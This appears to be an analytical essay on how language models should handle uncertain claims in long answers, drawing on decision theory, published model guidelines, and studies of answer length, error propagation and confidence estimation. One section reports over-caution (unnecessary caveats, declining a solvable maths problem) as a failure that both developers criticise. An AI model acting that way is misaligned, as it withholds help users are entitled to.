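L expresses how much truth one is willing to give up to avoid error, so no calculation gives its right value. William James made this point about human belief in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argued that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims, since a person could avoid all error by believing nothing. The essay replied to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James wrote that "our errors are surely not such awfully solemn things," and thought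 Clifford's view gave too much weight to the fear of being wrong.

Isaac Levi turned the trade-off into a decision rule in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). The rule covers vague answers as well as silence. Suppose there are n possible answers and ruling out any one is equally informative. An inquirer with boldness q, a number between 0 and 1, rules out every answer whose probability is below q/n and asserts that the truth is among the rest. Suppose the probability that Elsa Varnholt, the invented botanist, died in Dresden is 0.6, in Leipzig 0.2, in Jena 0.15 and in Berlin 0.05. At q = 1 the cut-off is 0.25, and the answer is "Dresden". At q = 0.7 it is "Dresden or Leipzig", and at q = 0.1 the inquirer rules out nothing. Like James, Levi let the inquirer set the balance between truth and error.

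For a chatbot, the balance should depend on how the user will use the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented elevator load limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. But users rarely say how much harm an error would do, so the model usually has to guess L as well as p.

### Judging claims one at a time

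Under the L/(1+L) rule, whether a claim is worth making depends only on the model's confidence in it and the penalty if it is wrong. The rule already cuts more from an answer with many weak claims, so on this view the unsupported share is redundant, and acting on it as well would do harm. If a model declined to give answer A because a fifth of its claims were weak, it would lose eight good claims worth 7.36 points. Raising its cut-off to 0.99 would have the same result.

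This rival view is strong, and it holds even in some cases where errors tend to occur together. The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent, so the rule still picks the best set of claims as long as each confidence reflects all the evidence the model has. If the model judges each claim in isolation, its confidence may leave some of that evidence out.

The biography has seven unsupported claims and three that look sound. Suppose that six out of seven claims to which a model gives a confidence of 0.9 are about subjects it has learned well, and 95% of those are true. The rest are about subjects it has barely learned, and only 60% of those are true. Overall, 90% are true, so the model is well calibrated. Suppose also that an answer with seven weak claims out of ten is ten times as likely on a barely learned subject as on a well-learned one. The odds that the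 model has learned the subject well then drop from 6:1 to 6:10, and the chance that a given sound-looking claim is true drops from 90% to about 73%. At L = 3, that is just low enough for the model to leave the claim out.

I made up these numbers for illustration, but the reasoning applies whenever a model's gaps cluster by subject.

The high share is evidence here about the remaining claims, so a model that had already adjusted its confidence in those claims to reflect it would not need to consider it again. Researchers could test whether real models already make this adjustment fully. They would first predict whether each claim is true from the model's confidence in it, then add the share of weak claims in the rest of the answer and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, the rival view is right about these cases.

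Linked errors can also change how much harm an answer does. If all forty claims in answer B depend on the model having identified the right person, and there is a 97% chance that it has, the expected number of false claims is still 1.2, but the answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. An entirely wrong biography may do much more harm than forty scattered errors, because it attaches one person's life to another's name. In that case, one warning that the model may have identified the wrong person would help the reader more than forty separate hedges.

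The rule also fails when the conclusion depends on one or two claims. Say a user asks whether an elevator can take a grand piano, and the model gives answer A. The eight strong claims are about how to wrap and move a piano, and the two weak ones are the piano's weight and the elevator's load limit. If the model drops the weak claims, the remaining eight are probably true but don't answer the question. The model should instead say that it doesn't know the two figures and suggest reading the sign in the elevator. A low unsupported share wouldn't make the answer safe either, since one wrong load limit among a hundred correct claims could still get someone hurt.

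### The preface paradox

In other cases, each claim is sound enough by itself, but the claims taken together are a problem. David Makinson described such a case in "The Paradox of the Preface" (1965). An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but also writes in the preface that some errors surely remain, because long books nearly always contain mistakes. All these beliefs seem reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson concluded that a person can rationally hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent.

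A model that follows the L/(1+L) rule can end up in the author's position. Suppose answer B had six more claims at 0.97, making 46 in total. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is just over 75%. At L = 3 the rule's threshold is 75%, so the model should assert each of the 46 claims and also assert that at least one is false.

Each claim can have a 97% chance of being true while all 46 together have about a 25% chance, without contradiction. The conflict appears only when every claim above a confidence cut-off is stated without its probability. Readers who see these plain statements may well take the whole answer to be as reliable as each of its parts.

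That mistake matters little to someone who wants a few facts about a botanist, but a great deal to someone who needs every part to be right, as with a computer program or assembly instructions. A program with forty steps, each 97% likely to be correct, works only about 30% of the time. If a failed program does three times as much harm as a working one does good, the program must be at least 75% likely to work to be worth providing, so each of the forty steps must be about 99.3% likely to be correct. At 97% per step, the program could have no more than nine steps.

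So an answer can warrant caution as a whole even when none of its parts does. But the expected share of faulty steps in answer B is only 3%, and it would stay at 3% if the program had four hundred steps. For readers who rely on the whole program, the chance of at least one error is a better guide. An honest warning like the author's preface would not help them find the faulty step, but running the program would.

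### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two developers who face these trade-offs in practice have published how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior." The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit when the uncertainty is greater and the consequences of an error are worse. This resembles a cut-off that rises with L.

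Most of OpenAI's guidance applies to individual claims. A model that lacks confidence should look the matter up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and it should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. It should give an uncertain number as a round figure or a range, such as "over 100" extinct species of large animals rather than "127". One provision does concern the uncertain share of the answer. A model that is uncertain about "a significant portion of its response" can, but need not, add a qualifier near that part or at the end. OpenAI does not say how large a significant portion is.

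Two examples in the same text show the difference between recall and extrapolation. An MD5 hash is a 32-character string that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so OpenAI wants the model to state it, and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. But for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash is a violation even if the model introduces it with "I believe".

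OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, call the shorter ranking in the December 2025 version "vague". It orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how far apart they are, so it fits any positive value of L and therefore any cut-off between 0 and 1.

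The ranking alone doesn't determine when the model should hedge a claim and when it should leave it out, but numerical scores can. Suppose a confident claim scores 1 if right and -3 if wrong, a hedged claim scores 0.8 if right and -0.6 if wrong, and silence scores 0. The model should then leave out claims it holds with confidence below about 0.43, hedge those between 0.43 and 0.92, and state the rest plainly. It would keep the two weak claims in answer A, with a hedge. If hedging reduced the penalty for a wrong claim by less, the model should drop them.

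OpenAI has since revised the text. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, removed guidance meant for models that don't reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Needless hedging and overclaiming are therefore both failures of honesty. They also count deliberately vague answers as dishonest if the aim is to avoid controversy or placate someone. Writing "in the later nineteenth century" because the exact year is in doubt would not be dishonest in this way.

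Both companies treat over-caution as a real problem. Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful answer is never "trivially 'safe'", and that the risk of too much caution is as real as the risk of harm. Their examples of over-caution include wishy-washy answers, unnecessary caveats, and poor answers to medical or legal questions. OpenAI lists the reply "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the model could have attempted the difficult mathematics problem it was given.

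The two texts may differ on whether a model should tell the user when it leaves out uncertain claims. OpenAI tells its models to omit uncertain details that aren't essential and does not ask them to mention the omission. Askell and colleagues object to a model that does a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. They are mainly concerned with deliberate holding back, but the same reasoning seems to apply when a model cuts seven of the ten claims in a biography. The model should probably tell the reader that it had little information.

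Neither company gives a value for L or a share at which caution should increase, and both describe aims that their models may not meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's text, calls that text a "north star". OpenAI has also had to correct for too much caution and too little at the same time. Its release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, made in response to user feedback, that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

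## Whether longer answers contain more unsupported claims

A developer who wants a model to take more care when more of its answer is guesswork needs a way to measure how much is guesswork. Length is the easiest candidate, since counting words doesn't require the model to judge which of its claims are supported. It also seems plausible that a model gives its best-supported claims first and then starts guessing. If so, the share of unsupported claims would rise with length, as well as their number.

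### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people, some well known and some obscure, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They also requested answers of the same lengths on 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. Only the subject and the requested length changed between prompts. An automatic checker then split each answer into claims and searched Wikipedia and Google results for support.

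The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The number of false claims rises more than these small falls suggest, because longer biographies also make more claims. For illustration, we assume that a biography makes 12 claims per 100 words, and we count every claim the checker rejects as false. For the last column, we also assume that each longer biography repeats the claims of the shorter one and adds new ones.

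| Requested words | Claims | Precision | False claims | Share false among the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 94.5% | 0.7 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 24 | 92.2% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 500 | 60 | 90.5% | 5.7 | 11% |

Precision falls by four points, but the longest biography contains about eight times as many false claims. The result was similar when GPT-4o chose the length itself. Those biographies contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, and between five and six of them lacked support.

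The last column also suggests that the error rate roughly doubles after the first hundred words and then hardly changes. In the biographies without a length instruction, the first sentence had a precision of 97% and the second 92%, while everything after the first sentence averaged 91%. The model probably does best on the first sentence because it usually gives a nationality, a profession and a birth date, which many sources repeat.

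Shorter answers are therefore more precise, but they also leave out many true claims. In the illustration, cutting a biography from 500 words to 100 removes about five false claims and 43 true ones. If every true claim is worth the same, the cut is worthwhile only when the error penalty L is above 8.5. The later details probably matter less to most readers than the opening ones, which would lower that threshold.

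### How accurate the checkers are

All these percentages depend on software that classifies claims as supported or unsupported. FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page. SAFE (2024) has a language model write five Google queries per claim and judge the claim from the results. Zhao and colleagues' BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for the claims that fail.

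Both FActScore and SAFE can reject true claims. In a biography of Lanny Flaherty, FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the fact appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. SAFE rejected the true claim that *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations after its searches kept returning the phrase "50 nominations", a total for all awards.

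Zhao and colleagues tested the accuracy of FActScore, SAFE and BAFE against the judgments of three people with full internet access, who checked 786 claims from 18 biographies by three models. FActScore agreed with the majority of the three people on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. BAFE took 7 minutes per answer, while SAFE took almost 29. The three people were unanimous on only 87% of the claims, partly because some claims have no clear answer, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability" of Egypt.

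Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, got a similar figure for SAFE on harder material. On more than 120 claims from answers to research questions, SAFE agreed with people 82% of the time about whether the cited source backed the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. They note that SAFE receives only search snippets, so it can miss support deeper in a page, such as in a table or footnote.

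BAFE disagrees with people on 11% of claims, and the effect it measured in biographies is four percentage points. The effect could still be real, because a checker that makes mistakes at the same rate at every length makes real differences look smaller. Suppose it wrongly rejects 4% of true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. A real fall in precision from 98% to 93% would then appear as a fall from 94.5% to 90.7%, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues measured.

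More worryingly, the checker may make more mistakes on longer answers. Longer answers contain more obscure details, which Wikipedia and search snippets may not cover. If true precision stayed at 98% but wrongful rejections rose from 4% to 8%, measured precision would fall from 94.5% to 90.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BAFE may lack coverage of specialized knowledge. Having people recheck the rejected claims from short and long answers would show how much of the measured fall is real.

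### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues treated the fall in accuracy as real and tested three explanations for it on the biographies: errors lead to further errors, the growing text makes the model less accurate, or the model runs out of reliable facts.

They looked for error propagation in two ways. First they marked each claim 0 if it had support and 1 if it didn't, and measured how strongly each mark went with the mark k places later:

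r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark of claim t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. A value of 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o's value was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. An unsupported claim therefore makes the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect does not last.

They also planted errors by changing a fact in the opening sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's birth date, and having GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. But the precision of the second sentence fell by only half a point, and the precision of everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In one case, they changed Cleveland to Cincinnati in the opening sentence about the radio host Mike Trivisonno, and GPT-4o immediately described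 his talk show in Cleveland. It also left out his birth date, which it had got wrong in the original version.

To test the second explanation, Zhao and colleagues had the model write between 100 and 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then about 200 words on the person's career. They scored only the career section, and its precision stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% however much text came before it. This rules out an effect from a few hundred words of earlier text, but the experiment didn't test very long texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about supplied documents, and for most of them fabrication rose as the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Every model tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10% of the questions about things that didn't exist.

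The test of the third explanation kept answer length fixed and varied how deeply the model had to go into one topic. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each split evenly between the two topics, so the total number of words on each topic was the same. Precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when each covered both. Across three pairs of topics, the gap ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

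This is good evidence that going deeper into a topic lowers precision even when the answer doesn't get longer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o runs out of reliable facts and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones, which would make the added claims extrapolation. But they can't directly observe the facts stored in the model, and one of their examples fits the explanation poorly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice to 2009. The 100-word version had already dated the appointment to February 2010, so the longer text changed an existing claim rather than adding a new one.

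Topic also mattered more than length. Answers on early life and personal life reached only 85.4% even in the better condition, about seven points below the career sections, which is a larger gap than the one between 100-word and 500-word answers.

### Where early errors do more damage

Other experiments have found much stronger links between early and late errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents SALT, a set of tasks built mainly to test confidence estimates, and reports results for more than 50 models. The tasks include multiplying two matrices, working out what a piece of code returns, and listing every animal in a passage in order. Each has one correct output that a program can compute, so scoring doesn't rely on a checker that could make mistakes.

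Accuracy fell over the course of an answer, and earlier errors strongly predicted later ones. Once 15% of the items so far were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. This could happen simply because some problems are harder than others, so Amit and colleagues also changed some earlier items from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then had the model write the next item again. Corrections raised the chance of the next item being right by 12 percentage points on average, and planted errors lowered it by 23. The share of correct items in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten items.

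Amit and colleagues also estimated the effect of length while holding the correctness of earlier items fixed. Accuracy fell as answers grew, but 95% of the fall came within the first 67 items. They correctly describe this effect as bounded, but it is not small. Even after an error-free start, the estimated chance that the next item is right drops from 92% to about 23% in the longest answers. They did not assign lengths at random, so this association may have other causes.

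One possible cause is the scoring, which compares items strictly by position. If a model skips one item, all the later ones shift, and most of them count as wrong even if the model got them right. This makes long answers look worse and makes errors seem more likely to lead to further errors. When Amit and colleagues realigned the answers before scoring them, precision rose, especially in the logic task. The edits avoid part of this problem because they replaced items without removing any.

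Errors can spread in some computations, such as logic puzzles, because a later step uses the result of an earlier one. A model that derives the wrong value for one variable may use it to derive the next. Most facts in a biography don't depend on each other this way. For example, a wrong birth date doesn't change which films Harrison Ford appeared in.

But dependence can't be the whole explanation, because the edits were made on only one task, and that task has none. The model translates a string of DNA letters, swapping A with T and C with G. Amit and colleagues chose this task because changing one letter doesn't affect the correct answer for any other. Models still did worse after planted errors. They may keep track of their place partly by comparing what they have written with the input, and wrong letters would interfere with that. GPT-4o's return to Cleveland suggests that a biography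 gives a model more cues for keeping its place.

The edits also differed in size, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. On the DNA task, a 10-point drop in the share of correct earlier items came with a drop of about 4 points in the chance that the next item was correct. At that rate, the planted errors in the first sentence of the biographies should have lowered the second sentence's accuracy by about 6 points, but they lowered it by only half a point. This is a rough comparison between very different tasks, and nobody has run the DNA experiment on tasks whose steps really depend on each other, where errors might spread further.

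Some evidence suggests that errors in recall are linked as well. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 600 subjects, putting five factual questions about each subject into a single request. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth. It also varied with the preceding answers. The next answer was right 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% of the time after four right answers.

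This may only show that models know some subjects better than others, although it looks like propagation. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew half their subjects from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, so a model that had already given four right answers was probably writing about something popular. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each biography's own average when computing their correlation, which removes differences of this kind. The two results are therefore compatible, since errors cluster by subject but spread very little within one biography. Such clustering would make a high share of unsupported claims a warning about the rest of an answer.

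In conversations, a model can also repeat its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with recent models and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared in later replies. Error rates rose from turn to turn on questions that required citations but fell in coding conversations, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

### Newer models and answers with search

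GPT-4o is an old model, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the biography experiment on the models of 2026. On LongFact, a set of questions about mostly well-documented subjects, Fan and colleagues put the error rate of the GPT-5 family at around 1%, so length can make little difference there. It could matter more on obscure subjects, and a repeat should concentrate on them.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tested models on 230 questions taken from real financial requests. The models could search and calculate, so they did not have to rely on memory. Auditors counted a claim as unconfirmed if nothing in the model's own research supported it and outside evidence either contradicted it or did not settle it. *AgenticFinBench* divided the answers of one model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed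 claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, but the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

Here the number of doubtful claims grew with length, but their share barely changed. We would expect this if precision falls because models run out of facts, since a model that can search doesn't run out in the same way. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction, where the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the story's length.

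Comparisons between models show even less of a link between answer length and the share of claims that are unsupported. The table gives some results from *AgenticFinBench*, with the software that ran each model in brackets. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Claims per answer | Unconfirmed share | Unconfirmed claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 32 | 1.4% | 0.4 |
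| Claude Opus 5.5 (DSH) | 47 | 9.4% | 4.4 |
| Seed-2.1-pro (Trae Work) | 49 | 28.1% | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Pi) | 56 | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Gemini CLI) | 85 | 6.7% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Pi) | 127 | 2.0% | 2.5 |

DeepSeek's answers were the longest, but they had one of the lowest shares of unconfirmed claims. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer claims in one software environment than in the other, but the share that were unconfirmed was over four times as high there.

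Errors in the same data cluster strongly. Kimi K3 averaged 73 claims per answer, of which 4.25% were unconfirmed. Only 61% of its answers contained at least one unconfirmed claim, compared with the roughly 96% expected for answers of that length if errors were independent. For every model and software combination, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for at least 38% of the unconfirmed claims.

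Research on legal questions also gives reason not to judge a model by the length of its answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, apparently because stronger models write more. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a system using GPT-5 made the most claims, about 18 per answer on European data protection law, and had the lowest share of answers with hallucinations, 20%. A system using the small model Llama 3 8B made far fewer claims, but 48% of its answers contained hallucinations.

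Very short answers can be unreliable too. *HalluScore* (2026), which tested models on a set of Arabic questions, found that Claude Opus, whose answers averaged 25 words, gave more partly wrong answers than GPT-5, whose answers averaged 8. But OpenAI's o3 gave the shortest answers of the three, averaging 5 words, and more than 80% of them were factually wrong.

Asking for a specific length can also change what a model writes about. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) added a requested length and structure to questions from LongFact, and the hallucination rate fell from 84% to 12% for one model and from 73% to 15% for another. A separate model judged what counted as a hallucination using its own knowledge, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but drops this large suggest that the answers differed in more than length. Similarly, asking GPT-4o for a 100-word biography may produce a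 different kind of text from asking for a 500-word one.

### Length as a stand-in for the unsupported share

Longer answers tend to contain more unsupported claims, at least when one model is answering one kind of question, but length is a poor guide to the share of claims that are unsupported. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's 500-word answers about viruses and historical events had a precision of 96.9%, while its 100-word biographies had 94.5%. A rule that made GPT-4o more cautious in longer answers would have added warnings to the more reliable text.

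When a model writes from memory about a single subject, the share of unsupported claims probably rises with the length of the answer, by a few percentage points and mostly near the start. A developer could use this when choosing a default answer length. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular answer needs a warning, because the subject, the model and access to a search engine all make a bigger difference than length.

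Length matters most when a user asks for more than the model can reliably supply. Someone who requests 500 words on an obscure botanist will probably get 500 words, even if the model has enough reliable information for only 100. The best response would be a shorter biography with a note explaining why it is short. To write one, the model has to recognize when its reliable information has run out, which it can't determine from a word count.

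## Whether a model can estimate the unsupported share of its answer

A model needs to estimate how likely each of its claims is to be right to notice that its reliable information has run out. Researchers have derived such estimates from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its assessment of its claims when asked, agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal activity. The average of these estimates across an answer predicts how much of it is wrong. The experiments again use factual precision as a proxy for reliable support.

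### How to compute a confidence

The cheapest estimate uses numbers the model produces anyway. Suppose the three tokens that carry a claim have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of those exact words. Products shrink as text gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probabilities are the only confidence signal available without elicitation or interpretation. But these probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model that has learned Elsa Varnholt's birthplace may still split its probability between "born in Leipzig" and "a native of Leipzig".

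A user can also ask the model for a number, such as 80%, or a phrase, such as "fairly sure". A related method called P(True) shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Agreement among repeated answers takes more computing. For a biography, the researcher has the model write several more biographies of the same person, and a second model counts how many of them support each claim in the first. If seven of ten do, the claim's confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, measures how widely the answers differ. It puts answers with the same meaning into one group and, in its simplest form, computes

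H = −Σ q ln q

where q is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers name Leipzig as the birthplace, two name Jena and one names Dresden, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests guessing, but H is not itself a probability of being right.

The last kind of estimate comes from inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many claims already known to be true or false and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A simple probe computes

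confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h stands for the activations and w and b for the values learned in training. A probe needs no extra answers, but it does need labelled claims and access to the model's internals, and it may fail on subjects unlike those it was trained on. It also shows only that the information is present. To find out whether a model uses a signal when it decides to answer, researchers have to alter the signal and see what changes.

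### A default of declining to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the names of sports. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

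The model had no information about anyone named Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could not find a record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. They seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". The default appears to come from post-training. Given plain text to continue instead of a dialogue, the same model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

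When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated some of the same familiarity features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these features inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

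In these examples, whether the model answered depended on how familiar the person was. Familiarity could indicate that a biography of Batkin would be mostly guesswork and one of Jordan mostly sound, but it could not identify the one wrong date in the biography of Jordan.

This evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one small model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by large amounts to see an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

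### The share of errors and their location

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, four of them false, and the model gives each claim a confidence of 0.8. One minus the average confidence gives an estimated false share of 20%, which is correct. But because every claim has the same confidence, the scores can't help identify the four false ones. Every pairing of a true claim with a false one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

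Averaging can also remove most of the random error in the confidences. If each of the 20 confidences is independently off by about 0.2, their average is off by only about 0.2/√20, or 0.04. Ranking compares individual confidences, so an error of 0.2 can easily put a false claim above a true one. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the confidences share. If every confidence is 0.1 too high, the estimated share of errors is 10 percentage points too low, however many claims there are.

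Chance also limits how accurately a model can estimate the share. Even if each of 20 claims really has an 80% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the number of false claims will typically differ from the expected four by about 1.8. That moves the false share about nine percentage points away from the expected 20%. With five claims, the typical difference is 18 points. Estimates of the share are therefore more accurate for long answers than for short ones.

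An estimated share is useful for deciding how cautious to be only if it changes from one answer to the next. Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every claim in the first, where nine are true, and 0.3 to every claim in the second, where three are true. Both estimated shares are exactly right, and the model could produce them using only a signal of how familiar each person is. The AUROC within each biography is 0.5, but pooling all 20 claims gives an AUROC of 0.81, because most of the true claims are in the first biography. A study may therefore report a good AUROC for pooled claims even if the confidence scores do little to locate errors in a single answer.

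### Adding up confidences in real answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence for single claims and whole answers. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on biographies and two broader sets of questions. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. For whole answers, the paper averaged the confidences of the answer's claims and compared the average with the answer's factual precision.

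The table gives results for biographies written by Llama 3 8B. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of items with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The last column shows how well the averaged confidence ranked the biographies by precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, claims | AUROC, claims | Calibration error, answers | Rank correlation, answers |
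|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other drafts that support the claim | 10.0 points | 0.83 | 5.6 points | 0.80 |
| The same, ignoring drafts that don't mention it | 37.4 points | 0.64 | 35.8 points | 0.71 |
| Model's own rating of the claim from 0 to 10 | 26.8 points | 0.71 | 25.7 points | 0.74 |
| P(True), each claim on its own | 32.6 points | 0.75 | 27.2 points | 0.58 |

Agreement with other drafts did best, and averaging across claims nearly halved its calibration error. Averaging hardly helped the model's own ratings, which would be expected if nearly all of them were too high. Even so, averaging the model's ratings of individual claims worked better than asking it about the whole biography, which gave a calibration error of 38.7 points. Semantic entropy, also applied to whole biographies, gave an error of 37.4 points.

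Counting drafts that left a claim out as evidence against it worked much better than ignoring them, so a model's failure to repeat a detail seems to be evidence that the detail is unreliable. Counting omissions this way also favours stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement was lowest in the middle of answers, probably because openings and endings tend to contain general remarks, such as that the person is famous, which nearly every draft repeats.

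The best estimates of the share were still rough. The average squared gap between estimated and measured precision was 0.033 for the Llama biographies, or a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. On LongFact, where most answers were more accurate, it was 0.011, or about 10 points. Estimates this rough can distinguish a mostly sound answer from a mostly invented one, but not an answer with 5% of its claims wrong from one with 15% wrong.

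The calibration error of the models' own ratings on biographies fell with model size, from 26.8 points for Llama 3 8B to 10.6 for Llama 3 70B, and from 41.5 for Qwen2 7B to 11.4 for Qwen2 72B. The calibration error of agreement barely changed. The two signals also complement each other. For Llama 3 8B, combining them with weights that shifted when they disagreed cut the calibration error for claims to 4.1 points and raised the AUROC to 0.85.

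### Finding errors within one answer

Zhang and colleagues calculated their AUROCs on claims pooled from many answers, so some of the 0.83 may come from distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones. Amit and colleagues ran a stricter test on SALT, the set of tasks with computable solutions. They calculated AUROC within single answers as well as across them, on six tasks with about 55,000 units in total, where a unit is, for example, one number in a matrix.

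Within one answer, many models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for single units. At the bottom of that range, confidence is no better than chance at showing which of two units is wrong. Across answers, the models ranked whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, significantly better than single units. A line combines several units, so some of the noise in their confidences may average out, much as it does when estimating the unsupported share.

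These figures may be a little too pessimistic, because SALT's strict scoring by position counts some correctly computed units as errors. A model that is rightly confident in those units would get a lower AUROC. The tasks also differ from recalling facts, although people do ask models to multiply matrices and trace code.

Amit and colleagues found that confidence computed from token probabilities was better than the confidence models stated, for both calibration and ranking. The sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities ranked units best, while the highest token probability in the unit was narrowly best for calibration. Without correction, the calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of answers to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, so the likely cause is that the probabilities stayed too high. If so, adding them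 up would underestimate the share of errors, and the underestimate would be largest in long answers.

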